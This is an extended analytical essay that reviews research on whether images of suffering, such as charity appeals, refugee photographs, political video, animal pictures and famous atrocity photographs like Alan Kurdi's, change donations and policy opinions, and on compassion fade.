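A charity can find out which appeal raises more money by sending different letters to random halves of its mailing list and comparing the donations. Hart and colleagues cite one such trial, by Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in which letters about an identifiable victim did no better than letters with statistics. The recipients were at home, with their own money and no researcher present.

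Small and colleagues call their own campus studies "field experiments", although the person who handed participants the appeal had just given them five dollars. Lee and Feeley found a higher average correlation in field studies (.13) than across all studies, but if their field category includes experiments like these, the higher figure is no guide to how a mailed appeal would do.

Other replications are also discouraging. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a working paper in which René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam concluded that the identifiable victim effect had failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The effects of asking for money face to face and of matching gifts had replicated much better. The team also checked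 the statistics in published papers on giving and found that 13 percent of the papers they could test contained an error that changed whether a result was statistically significant. Seventy percent of those errors favoured the paper's hypothesis.

*Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) found that real online donations also contradict a related laboratory result, the supposed preference for one victim over many.

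A picture can still raise a lot of money. Donations surged after the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian boy who drowned in 2015, was published. But that photograph was world news, and a charity cannot count on the same response to a picture in a mailing.

### Gifts and moral attitudes

After the appeal in the first Rokia experiment, Small and colleagues asked participants how much moral responsibility they felt to help and how appropriate it was to give money to the cause. Answers did not differ reliably between people who read about Rokia and people who read the figures, although those who read about Rokia gave more than twice as much in the standard version. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference in attitude.

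Larger studies had the same result. Majumder and colleagues asked participants whether they had a moral responsibility to help the sick child as much as they could, and including a name and picture made no reliable difference to their answers. Hart and colleagues asked about government funding for emergency food and shelter and for school meals and uniforms. Neither the photograph nor Rokia's story changed support for this funding.

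In another experiment by Hart and colleagues, participants read about poor single mothers in either the United States or Kenya, then said whether they supported government help for mothers in that country. The country explained about 16 percent of the variation in their answers. The appeal did not persuade participants to favor one country over the other, since the two groups were asked about different policies. Most participants presumably already had views on domestic and foreign aid, and changing the number of mothers in the text and pictures had no detectable effect on those views.

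All these researchers questioned people straight after a single appeal, so their results cannot show whether seeing such pictures for years changes what people think they owe to strangers. Donation totals cannot show this either, since people with opposite views on government aid may give Rokia the same amount.

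## Experiments on photographs and political opinion

Views on government aid barely changed in the fundraising experiments, but researchers had designed those experiments to study donations. Other studies have directly tested how pictures affect policy opinions, mostly using news photographs of refugees and war.

### Refugees

*Visual portrayals of people in need* (Dumitrescu and Bucy, 2021) reports three similar experiments in Sweden, the US and the UK, with more than 4,500 respondents in total. Each respondent saw one of 25 photographs from international news coverage of Syrian refugees, then reported their feelings and how much they supported government help for refugees. Some photographs showed children or visibly distressed adults, and others showed able-bodied men. The refugees appeared alone or in groups.

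People on the left felt about as much compassion whichever photograph they saw, but people on the right felt more when they saw children, whether or not the children looked distressed. People who felt more compassion also tended to support more state aid.

Dumitrescu and Bucy explain the difference through moral foundations theory, which holds that the left and right weigh moral concerns differently. On their reading, the left cares about anyone in need, while the right also cares about purity and so responds to innocent victims. A simpler explanation is that left-wing respondents already felt so much compassion for refugees that a child's face could add little. Researchers could test the two explanations by showing victims whom the left is less inclined to help, such as farmers ruined by an environmental law. If pictures of the farmers' children raised compassion on the left, the simpler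 explanation would become more plausible.

The evidence that pictures affect compassion is stronger than the evidence that compassion increases support for aid, because the researchers varied only the pictures, as in Dickert and colleagues' experiments on giving. The reported comparisons are also between photographs, so they show which kinds work better but not how much any photograph adds compared with showing none. These comparisons cannot establish Dumitrescu and Bucy's conclusion, in an article for the London School of Economics, that a visual campaign will change views only on the right, and only with pictures of vulnerable children.

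In the US and the UK, right-wing respondents reacted as strongly to a group of children as to one child, contrary to the identifiable victim effect. They were noticeably cooler towards groups of men. In Sweden, right-wing respondents felt as much for groups of men as for groups of children, but reacted particularly strongly to a single child.

Photographs of crowds may have the opposite effect to photographs of children. In an online experiment by Guadalupe Madrigal and Stuart Soroka, summarised by the University of Michigan (2021), photographs of large groups of migrants tended to lower Americans' support for immigration, while photographs of individuals tended to raise it, especially among people sensitive to threats. Soroka cautions in the University of Michigan's *News photos shape immigration attitudes* that a photograph's effect depends on what viewers already think.

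A German experiment complicates the idea that humanitarian pictures mainly persuade the right. In *The power of narratives*, Hillenbrand, Martorano and colleagues (2024) showed 2,012 people one of five short videos about Syrian refugees in Turkey. One gave only basic information. The other four also described either the hardship in the camps or the difficulty of integrating refugees in Germany, and mentioned either families with small children or young men. Participants then said whether they would support a petition for German funding of refugee camps abroad and another for admitting refugees to Germany.

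The hardship videos increased support for the camps but not for admitting refugees, and the evidence suggests that they affected left-wing viewers more than right-wing ones. Mentioning young men reduced support for admissions. Mentioning families made viewers more worried about the refugees' safety, but also about the cost to the welfare state. Many viewers apparently saw their sympathy for people in the camps as a reason to improve the camps, but not to admit the refugees.

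The versions with families also strongly increased support for the camps among West Germans, but among East Germans the effect was, if anything, negative. That regional difference needs to be replicated, because only about 400 people saw each video and a minority of them lived in the East. The experiment also varied the videos' message, including what they said about the refugees, so it cannot isolate the effect of the pictures.

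### Pictures beside words

News photographs usually come with an article. Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2015), in *A Clearer Picture*, separated the effects of photograph and article in an experiment with 1,082 American adults. They chose the conflict in the Central African Republic because it had received little coverage. One photograph showed victims of the fighting and the other showed militants. One version of a BBC article stressed the obligation to protect civilians, another stressed the risks of intervening, and a third did neither.

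Some participants saw only a photograph, for ten seconds. Others read an article, with or without a photograph, and had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds. All participants then rated their support for military intervention from 1 to 7, and how likely they were to discuss the conflict, donate, sign a petition or protest.

Among people who saw only a photograph, support for intervention averaged 4.43 for those shown the victims and 4.09 for those shown the militants. The difference is about 0.26 standard deviations and is borderline statistically significant. The sympathy aroused by the two photographs differed by 1.31 points, almost four times the difference in support.

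Powell and colleagues conclude that pictures alone influence people more than text alone, since the two slanted articles produced a difference in support of only 0.09 points. The evidence for that conclusion is weak for policy opinions. Each article-only group had fewer than 60 people, about half as many as each photograph group, and chance could easily explain the gap between 0.34 points for photographs and 0.09 for articles. The articles did affect people who already knew something about the conflict.

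It is also unclear whether the photograph of victims increased support. People who read the neutral article without a photograph averaged 4.51, slightly more than people who saw the victims. The comparison is rough because those people had read about the war, but the photograph of militants may have caused the difference between the two photographs by reducing support for intervention.

When a photograph and an article appeared together, average support was 4.66 after the article about obligation and 4.43 after the article about risk, a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. The choice of photograph made almost no difference.

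The paper's abstract says that the photograph instead determined what people intended to do, but the average across the four intentions did not differ reliably. The paper reports a reliable difference only for the intention to donate, which was 0.32 points (about 0.21 standard deviations) higher with the photograph of victims. A photograph of armed men gives people less reason to donate to a relief fund. The paper also misprints a test statistic for intentions among people who saw only a photograph. It gives 9.74 where the averages imply about 4.9, but the result remains statistically significant.

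The study used only one photograph for each side of the argument, so a different picture of victims could have been more or less persuasive. But earlier work that Powell and colleagues review also suggests that text can weaken a photograph's effect. In 2006, Michael Pfau and colleagues found that people who saw photographs of the Iraq war with only a caption supported the US presence there slightly less than people who saw photographs with a full story. The caption-only group also felt more negative emotion.

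### Video against a transcript

Even if a still photograph adds little to an article, video with sound might add more. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared video with text in two experiments, with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips in total. The first experiment used 48 political advertisements, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or receive nothing.

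The researchers asked participants whether the event in the clip had really happened and whether they agreed with its message. For example, they asked whether Senator Bernie Sanders had said that public college tuition should be free, and whether it should be. Compared with the transcript, video increased belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second, but it increased agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11. The results were similar for people of different ages, parties and levels of political knowledge.

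These differences in agreement between video and transcript can fairly be called "minimal", but the transcripts themselves had little effect. Compared with receiving nothing, reading a transcript increased agreement by 0.07 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second. Adding the advantage of video brings these increases to about 0.15 and 0.25, roughly double. That difference could matter to a campaign that pays for each viewer.

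Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that worries about the persuasive power of deepfakes may be somewhat premature. However, the clips they tested were genuine, and for many of them, believing that the event happened gives little reason to accept the message. A viewer can be certain that Sanders called for free tuition and still oppose it. If a video shows soldiers shooting prisoners, believing that the shooting happened provides most of the reason to accept the message. An increase of 0.26 standard deviations in belief could therefore have a larger effect on attitudes to a war than on attitudes to tuition fees.

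Video does not always have an advantage, either. Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2018), in *Video Killed the News Article*, compared online news videos and articles about refugees. According to a summary by NewsLab, the 923 Dutch participants had stronger intentions to help after reading an article than after watching a video, whether the story presented refugees as victims or as a threat.

### Animals

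Campaigns for animals rely heavily on pictures, from portraits of polar bears to hidden-camera footage from farms. *A scoping review into the impact of animal imagery on pro-environmental outcomes* found 38 papers that had tested people's responses to such pictures by 2019. Many showed only that people who saw more pictures of animals also cared more about conservation, but people who already care about conservation may watch more nature programmes.

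The review found some evidence that shocking pictures raise money. When British adults split a donation between two photographs of rhinos, they gave more to a dead, bloodied rhino than to a live, visibly injured one. People with more education gave less to the bloodier picture. Because participants had to divide the money, the test shows which picture they preferred but not whether gore increases total donations.

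Cheerful pictures can do harm. People who watched a commercial that used a chimpanzee for entertainment, for example by showing it at work in an office, were less likely to donate to a conservation charity than people who watched footage of wild chimpanzees, and more likely to want a chimpanzee as a pet. Other experiments suggest that such pictures make a species seem safe, since Americans who saw a primate with a human nearby were less likely to believe that the species was threatened. This false belief made helping seem unnecessary, though the picture aroused no hostility to chimpanzees.

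Pictures do not always sway the unconvinced. According to the review, emotive pictures of animals had the greatest effect on people who were already the most involved in environmental causes. By contrast, Dumitrescu and Bucy found that the side less sympathetic to refugees responded to the choice of picture. This may be because pictures of children appeal to a concern that almost everyone shares, while concern for animals varies more.

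Viewers would have to change more in response to pictures of farm animals, because most of them eat meat. *Interventions targeting conscious determinants of human behaviour*, a systematic review of attempts to reduce meat eating, describes two randomised trials that used pictures and text to make people think about slaughter. In one version, participants saw a cow, read that it would go to a slaughterhouse, and had to think about what would happen to it. None of the four versions tested reduced the amount of meat people intended to eat. Neither trial measured what participants actually ate.

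*Consumers' Attitudes towards Animal Suffering*, another systematic review, offers a reason for such failures. Learning how animals suffer on farms can prompt people to justify eating meat, which makes them less willing to cut back. A viewer who feels guilty about a calf can relieve the guilt by giving up beef or by deciding that calves don't suffer much, and the second is easier. The review also describes cases where words alone had some effect. In one, 150 of 590 Germans said they expected to eat less meat after reading newspaper-style articles about what meat production does to animals.

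A more recent study, *Public Perceptions of Calf Disbudding Techniques Used on Texas Farms*, appears to show a large effect. Participants saw pictures of farmers removing calves' horn buds. Their average score for how often they bought beef fell from 4.14 before the pictures to 3.15 afterwards, and to 2.92 at a further assessment. The first fall is about 0.7 standard deviations, several times the effect of video on political attitudes.

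These answers are unlikely to describe what people bought. Participants probably answered both times in one sitting, which would have left no time to buy less beef in between. They could also tell what the pictures were for, and no comparison group answered the same questions twice without seeing the pictures. Buying, eating and serving beef are different activities, but all three ended with the same average, 2.92, which suggests that participants were expressing general disapproval.

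### The effects side by side

The table puts results from three of these studies in standard deviations.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and colleagues (2015) | Photograph of victims or militants, no article | Support for intervention | 0.26 |
| Powell and colleagues (2015) | Same photographs, with an article | Support for intervention | About 0 |
| Powell and colleagues (2015) | Same photographs, with an article | Intention to donate | 0.21 |
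| Wittenberg and colleagues | Video or transcript | Belief that the event happened | 0.26 to 0.28 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Video or transcript | Agreement with the message | 0.08 to 0.11 |
| *Public Perceptions of Calf Disbudding Techniques Used on Texas Farms* | Before or after pictures, no control group | Reported beef buying | About 0.7 |

The largest estimate comes from the study with the weakest design. Wittenberg and colleagues report the most precise estimates of an effect on attitudes, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Those estimates cover the combined effect of everything that video adds to a transcript, including voices and music.

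### How the designs bias the results

Participants in these experiments had to pay attention. Wittenberg and colleagues removed people who failed a test of whether they had watched and listened to a short clip, and only 4,266 of the 8,381 people who entered their first survey stayed in the sample. The estimates are therefore too high for an ordinary audience, which pays less attention. If one person in five looks at a photograph in a feed, and it shifts the opinions of those who look by 0.10 standard deviations, the average effect across everyone who scrolls past is 0.02 standard deviations.

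Forced attention may have the opposite effect on comparisons between pictures and text. Outside an experiment, people might stop for a video but skip an article, so making everyone attend to both would hide part of the video's advantage. David Rand, one of Wittenberg's co-authors, raises this possibility in MIT News' *Is watching believing?*. The evidence that pictures attract readers is mixed. In Powell's 2015 experiment, participants rated material with a picture as more attention-grabbing. But when Powell, van der Meer and Peralta let people choose which news to read, in *Picture power*, headlines influenced their choices far more than pictures did. That result may not apply to apps that play videos automatically, because the participants chose from a silent list of news stories.

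Effects measured immediately are probably larger than they would be a week later. Wittenberg and colleagues accept that video's small advantage may fade. They cite earlier research in which newspaper opinion pieces had lasting effects on policy views, while political advertisements had small, short-lived effects. If the effects of text last longer than those of video, an immediate test will favour video.

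Experiments that show people pictures only once can be biased in either direction. They underestimate what years of similar pictures might do, and people in the comparison group have usually seen many such pictures already. By 2021, nearly all Europeans must have seen photographs of Syrian refugees. Powell and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing an obscure war, but people may change their minds more easily about a war they have barely heard of than about one they have argued over for years. Opponents in a real dispute also publish their own pictures, which a one-sided experiment leaves out.

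Self-reports usually exaggerate the effect, since people can promise to donate or to give up beef without having to do it. But self-reports may understate shifts towards unpopular opinions. A viewer who becomes more hostile to refugees after seeing a picture of a crowd of young men may prefer not to say so. Researchers can reduce both problems by giving answers real consequences. In *Impact of NGOs' undercover videos on citizens' emotions and pro-social behaviors*, a randomised trial with a representative French sample, part of each participant's payment depended on their decisions.

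## What followed the publication of famous atrocity photographs

Outside an experiment, people can ignore news photographs, but a few have reached millions of people within a day, including many who had paid little attention to the subject before. Some are credited with changing policies or ending wars. Donation records and opinion surveys make it possible to check the effects of one of them fairly closely.

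### Alan Kurdi

Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy, drowned on 2 September 2015 with his mother and brother when their boat capsized on the way from Turkey to Greece. The photojournalist Nilüfer Demir photographed his body lying face down at the water's edge and a policeman carrying it away. Peter Bouckaert of Human Rights Watch then posted the story on Twitter. *The Iconic Image on Social Media* (Vis and Goriunova, 2015) reports that the pictures reached almost 20 million screens in 12 hours. They were on front pages around the world the next day.

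By then the war in Syria had lasted more than four years and killed about 250,000 people. Newspapers had often reported that refugees, including children, were drowning on the way to Europe. The photographs therefore added few new facts about the crisis, which makes the response to them more interesting.

### A surge of donations

The Swedish Red Cross had been collecting money for Syrian refugees since 4 August. The table shows its average daily income from this appeal, excluding single gifts of more than a million kronor.

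| Period | Kronor per day | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | 1 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | 56 |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 12 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 |

In the first week, the fund received about 13 million kronor (roughly $1.5 million) more than it would have at the old rate. In the second week, it received about 2.6 million kronor extra. By the sixth week, income was no longer reliably above its old level, although tens of thousands of people a month were seeking asylum in Sweden that autumn.

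The number of gifts rose more than a hundredfold, faster than their total value, so the average gift must have shrunk by at least 40 percent. The surge came from more people giving rather than from larger gifts. This helps reconcile the surge with the experiments in which adding a child's photograph to an appeal made little difference. Everyone in those experiments had already been shown the appeal, whereas most Swedes had probably never thought about the Red Cross fund. A photograph on every front page could lead them to give without making any of them unusually generous.

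Some of the giving lasted. In August, 106 people signed up to give every month, and in September 1,061 did. The published share who had cancelled by January 2016 is 0.02 percent, which would be a fifth of one person, so it may be a mistake for 2 percent, or about 21 people. On either figure, almost all the September donors were still giving. However, monthly gifts continue unless the donor cancels, so they are not evidence that donors still felt as they had in September.

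### Opinion in Portugal

Interviewers for the European Social Survey, a large academic survey, were already working in Portugal when Alan Kurdi died. Heizler and Israeli (2024), in *Does a Tragic Event Affect Different Aspects of Attitudes toward Immigration?*, compared 231 people interviewed between 10 June and the end of August with 251 interviewed between 3 September and 5 October. Opposition to admitting immigrants was 0.24 standard deviations lower in the later group, about the same difference as that associated with seven more years of education. The later group was also less likely to mind having an immigrant of another race as a boss or an in-law.

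The later group was no less likely to believe that immigrants took jobs, increased crime or undermined the country's culture. If anything, it was slightly more worried, and the margin of error rules out a fall in worry anywhere near 0.24. So attitudes seem to have softened while beliefs about the consequences of immigration stayed the same.

An earlier paper on the same survey, Heizler and Israeli's *The identifiable victim effect and public opinion toward immigration* (2021), found that the effect lasted a little over a month before opposition returned to its old level. Surveys taken years apart would miss such a change. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Refugees welcome?*, for example, compares European support for generous asylum decisions in 2002, 2014 and 2016.

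The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.05 to 0.43. Heizler and Israeli checked that the two groups had similar backgrounds and that answers to a question about gay rights had not shifted. But their statement that they know of no other relevant events in Europe in those months is hard to accept, because in the first days of September thousands of refugees were stuck at Budapest's main railway station, and Germany and Austria let them in. Only about 40 of the Portuguese interviews took place in the first half of September, so most of the later group had weeks to absorb that news too.

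### An experiment in Sweden

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. The political scientists Jacob Sohlberg, Peter Esaiasson and Johan Martinsson ran one in Sweden, as part of a panel survey conducted in the weeks after Alan Kurdi's death. Heizler and Israeli recount that in September the picture increased support for a more liberal refugee policy on both the left and the right. By October, people's responses to it depended on their politics.

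Near the end of the survey, 95 percent of respondents said they had already seen the picture. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a reminder, and probably understates the effect of seeing the picture for the first time. It also cannot show that compassion caused the change in opinion. Asking about compassion before policy could have influenced the answers about policy, and asking about it afterwards could have let the policy question influence the answers about compassion.

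The researchers attribute the change in October to people having had time to think about what a liberal policy would involve. That is plausible, but only exposure to the picture was random, and events in Sweden between the two surveys may also have contributed. A country report by Tent (2015), a foundation that works on refugee issues, describes arson attacks on asylum centres that October and racially motivated stabbings at a school near Gothenburg. The anti-immigration Sweden Democrats were also surging in the polls. The same photograph may have meant something different to voters who had since come to see refugees as the subject of a national emergency.

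In November the government sharply tightened its refugee policy, as the news site The Local reported. *Regaining control?*, a study of border controls and public opinion, found that the Swedish controls briefly reduced opposition to immigration. A poll that winter could therefore have shown friendlier attitudes even if the photograph had had no effect.

### One year later

Fewer studies followed the same people for longer. *The Role of Social Media in Shaping Solidarity and Compassion Fade* (Thomas, Cary and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 237 people in September 2015 and again in November 2016. It measured solidarity with refugees by asking participants about donations, petitions and whether they felt they stood with Syrians. It also let them direct ten Australian cents either to Syrian refugees or to disadvantaged Australian children.

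In the first survey, people who had engaged more with the picture on social media felt more strongly that they belonged to a pro-refugee group, and people who felt this showed more solidarity. A year later, engagement, the sense of belonging and solidarity had declined together. People who reported more distress also tended to disengage more. Thomas and colleagues call the decline compassion fade, a term more often used for a fall in concern as the number of victims grows.

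These results are weak evidence about the general public because the participants came from the mailing lists of two non-governmental organisations, their average age was 53, and 72 percent had a university degree. The first survey took place after the photograph appeared, so it cannot show how much solidarity the participants had felt in August. The researchers asked about distress only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether the distress came before or after people lost interest.

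*After Aylan Kurdi* has a better baseline. It analyses 41,253 tweets from the week before the pictures appeared, the week they appeared, and ten weeks later, at the time of the terrorist attacks in Paris. People who had discussed the harm and threats that refugees faced were still expressing solidarity ten weeks later, according to *Polarization is the psychological foundation of collective engagement*, a review of research on collective action. Talking about refugees may have sustained people's support, but people who already cared more probably also talked more.

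### What governments did

After the photograph of Alan Kurdi's body was published, the British prime minister, David Cameron, said that "as a father" he had felt deeply moved. Within weeks, the European Union approved a plan to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers among its members. People also credit the photograph with some decisions it cannot have caused, such as Germany's open policy towards Syrian refugees, which Angela Merkel's government had announced shortly before Kurdi died.

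The evidence that the photograph affected policy is strongest in Canada, where the death became an issue in the 2015 election. About 40,000 Syrian refugees settled there over the next two years, and *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* cites a survey in which 83 percent of private refugee sponsors said the death had influenced them "very" much or "somewhat". The survey covered only people who had become sponsors, so it cannot show how many would have sponsored refugees anyway. *The governmental health policy-development process for Syrian refugees*, a case study of Lebanon and Ontario, concludes that the photograph also sped up health policy for refugees in Ontario.

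But Canadians were responding to more than the photograph. Alan Kurdi's aunt lived in Canada and had asked the government, without success, to help bring some of the family there. Canadians could therefore read that their country might have prevented his death, which they could not have learned from the photograph.

The response elsewhere was weaker. Vis and Goriunova's collection found that the British public had responded forcefully while the government went on tightening asylum law. It also traced online allegations that blamed Alan Kurdi's family for his death. Grief over his death could be used to argue for closing the route his family had tried to take as well as for opening it. In March 2016, politicians cited him in support of an agreement with Turkey that in effect closed that route.

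Donations may have responded much more clearly than policy partly because giving was easy. The Conversation's *How much power can one image actually have*, an article about a later photograph of drowned migrants, argues that a picture briefly motivates people to act, and that they usually do if they have effective options. A Swede could give to the Red Cross in minutes, but no comparably simple step would have ended the war in Syria.

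### Separating the picture from the event

Within a few days, a boy died, a photograph of him appeared, newspapers and politicians discussed both, and charities presumably asked for money more often than usual. Comparing Red Cross donations before and after therefore gives only the combined effect of these events. Heizler and Israeli rightly describe the evidence linking the photograph to the donations as circumstantial.

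Other disasters give some idea of what would have happened without the photograph. In April 2015, about 1,200 people drowned in two shipwrecks within a week, but Heizler and Israeli found no comparable change in Portuguese opinion. The drowning of 700 refugees in May 2016 drew much less media coverage and no compassionate response from politicians, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*. It seems very likely that a drowning in September 2015 without a striking photograph would have brought the Red Cross little extra money. The photograph was probably necessary for the surge, but nobody can say how much of the 56-fold increase it would have produced without the coverage.

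Some of the coverage was about the picture's power. Mortensen, Allan and Peters examined how newspapers discussed the significance and influence of the photographs. A report that a picture has shocked the world gives people another reason to look at it, and may lead them to remember it as more influential than it was.

### The napalm photograph

Writers make larger claims for older photographs, usually with less evidence. In June 1972, a South Vietnamese plane mistakenly dropped napalm on the village of Trang Bang, and a photographer took a picture of nine-year-old Kim Phuc, badly burned, running naked down the road. Nick Ut, long credited with the picture, has told interviewers that it "stopped the war in Vietnam". *The Meaning of the Vietnam War*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at Austin, lists it among pictures that helped turn Americans against the war.

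The polls do not fit this account. Jacoby's *The real legacy of napalm girl* cites Gallup surveys in which more than half of Americans already called US involvement a mistake in August 1968. The figure was 61 percent in May 1971, a year before the photograph, and changed little afterwards. The picture did not bring American troops home either. Nearly all US combat units had already left by June 1972, according to Media Myth Alert's *Exaggerating the power of napalm girl photo* (2014), and the war went on for almost three more years.

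These figures are strong evidence against the claim that the photograph turned public opinion, but weaker evidence against the more modest claim, which Jacoby also rejects, that it deepened existing opposition. Someone who already called the war a mistake could have become angrier or joined a protest without changing their answer to Gallup. That may have happened, but showing it would take evidence other than these polls.

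The effect of other Vietnam photographs is harder to judge. The Texas page also includes the February 1968 picture of a South Vietnamese police chief about to shoot a prisoner. Opposition to the war reached a majority that August, so the picture could have contributed. But the shooting took place during the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam that contradicted official claims of progress. Tet could have turned Americans against the war even without the photograph.

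Even a picture that changed public opinion might not have shortened the Vietnam War. The historian Andrew Priest calls it a myth that American public opinion ended the war, though the view is common.

The napalm photograph may have more clearly affected beliefs about who was responsible, although it does not show who dropped the napalm. During the 1972 presidential campaign, George McGovern said that it had been "dropped in the name of America", and Susan Sontag later wrote that Kim Phuc had been "sprayed by American napalm". *50 Years After ‘Napalm Girl,’ Myths Distort the Reality* (2022) traces how this false attribution spread. As with misleading captions, a genuine photograph seems to have supported a false account of what it showed.

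### The photographs from Abu Ghraib

American guards photographed themselves abusing Iraqi detainees at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad. Earlier news articles about the same abuse had drawn much less attention than the photographs, which set off the scandal when they appeared in April 2004. People who think the photographs changed public opinion can point to this difference.

The photographs added proof as well as emotional force. A reader could dismiss a detainee's testimony as enemy propaganda, but the guards' own pictures were very hard to explain away. Much of their effect probably came from that proof, so a faked picture could have had a similar effect only while people believed it was real.

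The photographs also appeared during a month of heavy fighting in Fallujah, one of the deadliest months for US forces up to then. Bad news from the battlefield alone could have reduced support for the war that spring. But it would not have made people angry about the treatment of prisoners, so the photographs probably had more effect on that issue than on support for the war.

### Photographs that did not become famous

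Famous photographs are a poor sample for judging how much effect photographs usually have, because the response to a picture is part of what makes it famous. Suppose newspapers print 1,000 photographs of atrocities and none has any effect, but donations happen to surge in the week after fifty of them for unrelated reasons. Those fifty will appear to have caused a surge. If people remember them and forget the rest, famous photographs will seem very powerful. Real photographs do sometimes have effects, but the same selection will exaggerate them, just as publishing only successful experiments exaggerates an effect.

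Many atrocity photographs have been forgotten. In July 2014, *The New York Times* published a photograph of a child killed in an air strike on Gaza. The child lay in much the same position as Alan Kurdi, but the picture did not become a comparable symbol. Vis and Goriunova ask why the deaths of other young children in the Mediterranean did not attract wide attention. One possible reason is that the picture of Alan Kurdi was not graphic, so people were more willing to share it. Editors and social media users may therefore filter out some of the most disturbing pictures before the public can respond.

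For a fairer test, researchers would have to choose the photographs without knowing what followed. They could take every front-page picture of a dead or injured child over ten years, for example, and record donations and public opinion after each one. The average effect would almost certainly be much smaller than the Swedish surge.

Sometimes the same picture has both failed and succeeded. *A horrific photo of a drowned Syrian child* (2016), a history of humanitarian photography, describes the campaign against atrocities in the Congo, where Belgium's King Leopold II ran a brutal rubber trade. The journalist Edmund Morel published photographs of victims, including one of a father looking at the severed hand and foot of his five-year-old daughter. The photographs outraged his readers, but no mass movement followed, and his campaign was losing momentum within a couple of years.

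Alice Harris, the missionary who had taken the photograph of the father, then toured Britain with her husband John, showing slides and describing what they had seen. They had churches to speak in, a network of supporters at home and abroad, and the moral authority of missionaries. The campaign grew into an international movement, and the photograph of the father became its most widely reproduced picture.

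## Whether compassion wears out with numbers and repetition

Most photographs of suffering change little, and people often blame compassion fatigue. The phrase covers two claims: that viewers respond less when a picture shows more victims, and that they respond less after seeing many such pictures. A charity could test the first claim with a single mailing, by showing some donors one hungry child and others eight. To test the second, it would have to send the same donors pictures for months and see whether they gave less over time.

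*Compassion fade* here means a fall in feeling or help per victim as the number of victims grows, and *compassion fatigue* means a supposed fall in an audience's response after repeated exposure to suffering. Researchers use the terms less consistently, and Meier notes that compassion fade has also been called compassion fatigue, compassion collapse and psychic numbing.

Compassion fatigue has a third meaning, which according to the essayist Gabbert (2018) was a concept in health care before a similar idea appeared in media studies. It describes carers whose daily contact with suffering leaves them exhausted and less able to empathise. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, cite research in which carers responsible for more people tended to report more compassion fatigue. Journalists who interview victims of violence can suffer in much the same way. Psychologists still disagree about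 whether carers lose the ability or the motivation to empathise, as *Kindergarten teachers' compassion fatigue* explains. Evidence about carers is a poor guide to newspaper readers, because readers can turn the page and carers cannot easily get away from the suffering.

### One child, two children or eight

The claim that compassion wears out with numbers has a modest version and a strong one. In the modest version, each additional victim adds less to people's concern than the one before. Slovic and colleagues called this *psychophysical numbing* in 1997, though the looser term *psychic numbing* is more common. In the strong version, total concern falls as victims are added, so eight children together receive less concern than one child would alone.

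In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues argue that this fall can begin with the second child. They asked 208 students in Sweden how much they would hypothetically give, up to 70 kronor. Students who saw a picture and description of either Rokia or a boy called Moussa offered 37.7 kronor on average, and students who saw both children offered 26.3. When 168 other students made the choice with real money, the averages were closer, at 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two. That difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks whether two children raised less but not whether they raised more.

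In another experiment, 107 students each saw appeals for one, two and eight children, knowing that one of their decisions would count for real.

| Children in the appeal | Average gift (kronor) | Gift per child (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 11.7 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 2.7 |

The total gift fell by 3.6 kronor, or about 14 percent, and that is the fall that needs explaining. The gift per child fell by almost 90 percent, but it would have fallen nearly as far if every student had given the same sum regardless of the number of children shown. That would be a reasonable way to give, because 25 kronor buys as much food whether the leaflet shows one hungry child or eight.

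The researchers also recorded activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling, as a sign of pleasant feeling. This activity fell as the number of children rose, while activity in a muscle used for frowning did not change reliably. The students may have felt less pleasure in helping, rather than less pity.

Presenting the children as a family removed the effect. In an experiment with hypothetical donations, 131 students offered 20.0 kronor for eight unrelated children and 32.1 for the same eight presented as a family, about as much as for a single child. The family appeared together in one photograph and the unrelated children in separate ones, so either the word or the picture could have raised the offers. The experiment also needs repeating because each group had only about 26 students.

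Larger experiments have not found that people give less when there are more victims. In Hart and colleagues' study of single mothers, 924 Americans read about one named woman, five named women, millions of women described in statistics, or one woman along with the statistics, with pictures to match. The number of women made no reliable difference to participants' feelings, the money they said they would give or their willingness to volunteer. One weakness is that even the lone mother had children to feed, so nobody read about a single victim.

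Some earlier research on attitudes to policy had found the reverse of compassion fade. Hart and colleagues describe work by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, in which Americans supported welfare more after seeing statistics about poverty than after a story about one poor person. A story about an individual can prompt people to ask what that person did wrong. In an earlier experiment by Hart, people who read about the danger to many polar bears supported climate policies more than people who read about one bear. An appeal about a single victim could therefore raise money while weakening support for government action, though Hart and colleagues measured both effects and found neither.

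The main meta-analysis, *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), supports compassion fade, at least for helping. Butts and colleagues combined 95 samples totalling 13,259 people and found that larger groups of victims reduced both the intention to help and actual help. People expected to feel less good about helping a larger group and thought their help would achieve less. They did not report significantly less concern for the victims, so "compassion fade" may be a misleading name for the effect.

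The samples averaged only about 140 people. A meta-analysis of mostly small studies also supported the identifiable victim effect, but large replications later failed to find it, so some caution is warranted here too.

### Do people hold their feelings back?

If people do feel less for a crowd, there are two main explanations. Slovic thinks human feelings respond to individuals, so a crowd never arouses much feeling in the first place. Cameron and Payne think a crowd could arouse a great deal, but people stop themselves from feeling it because they expect caring about so many to be expensive or overwhelming.

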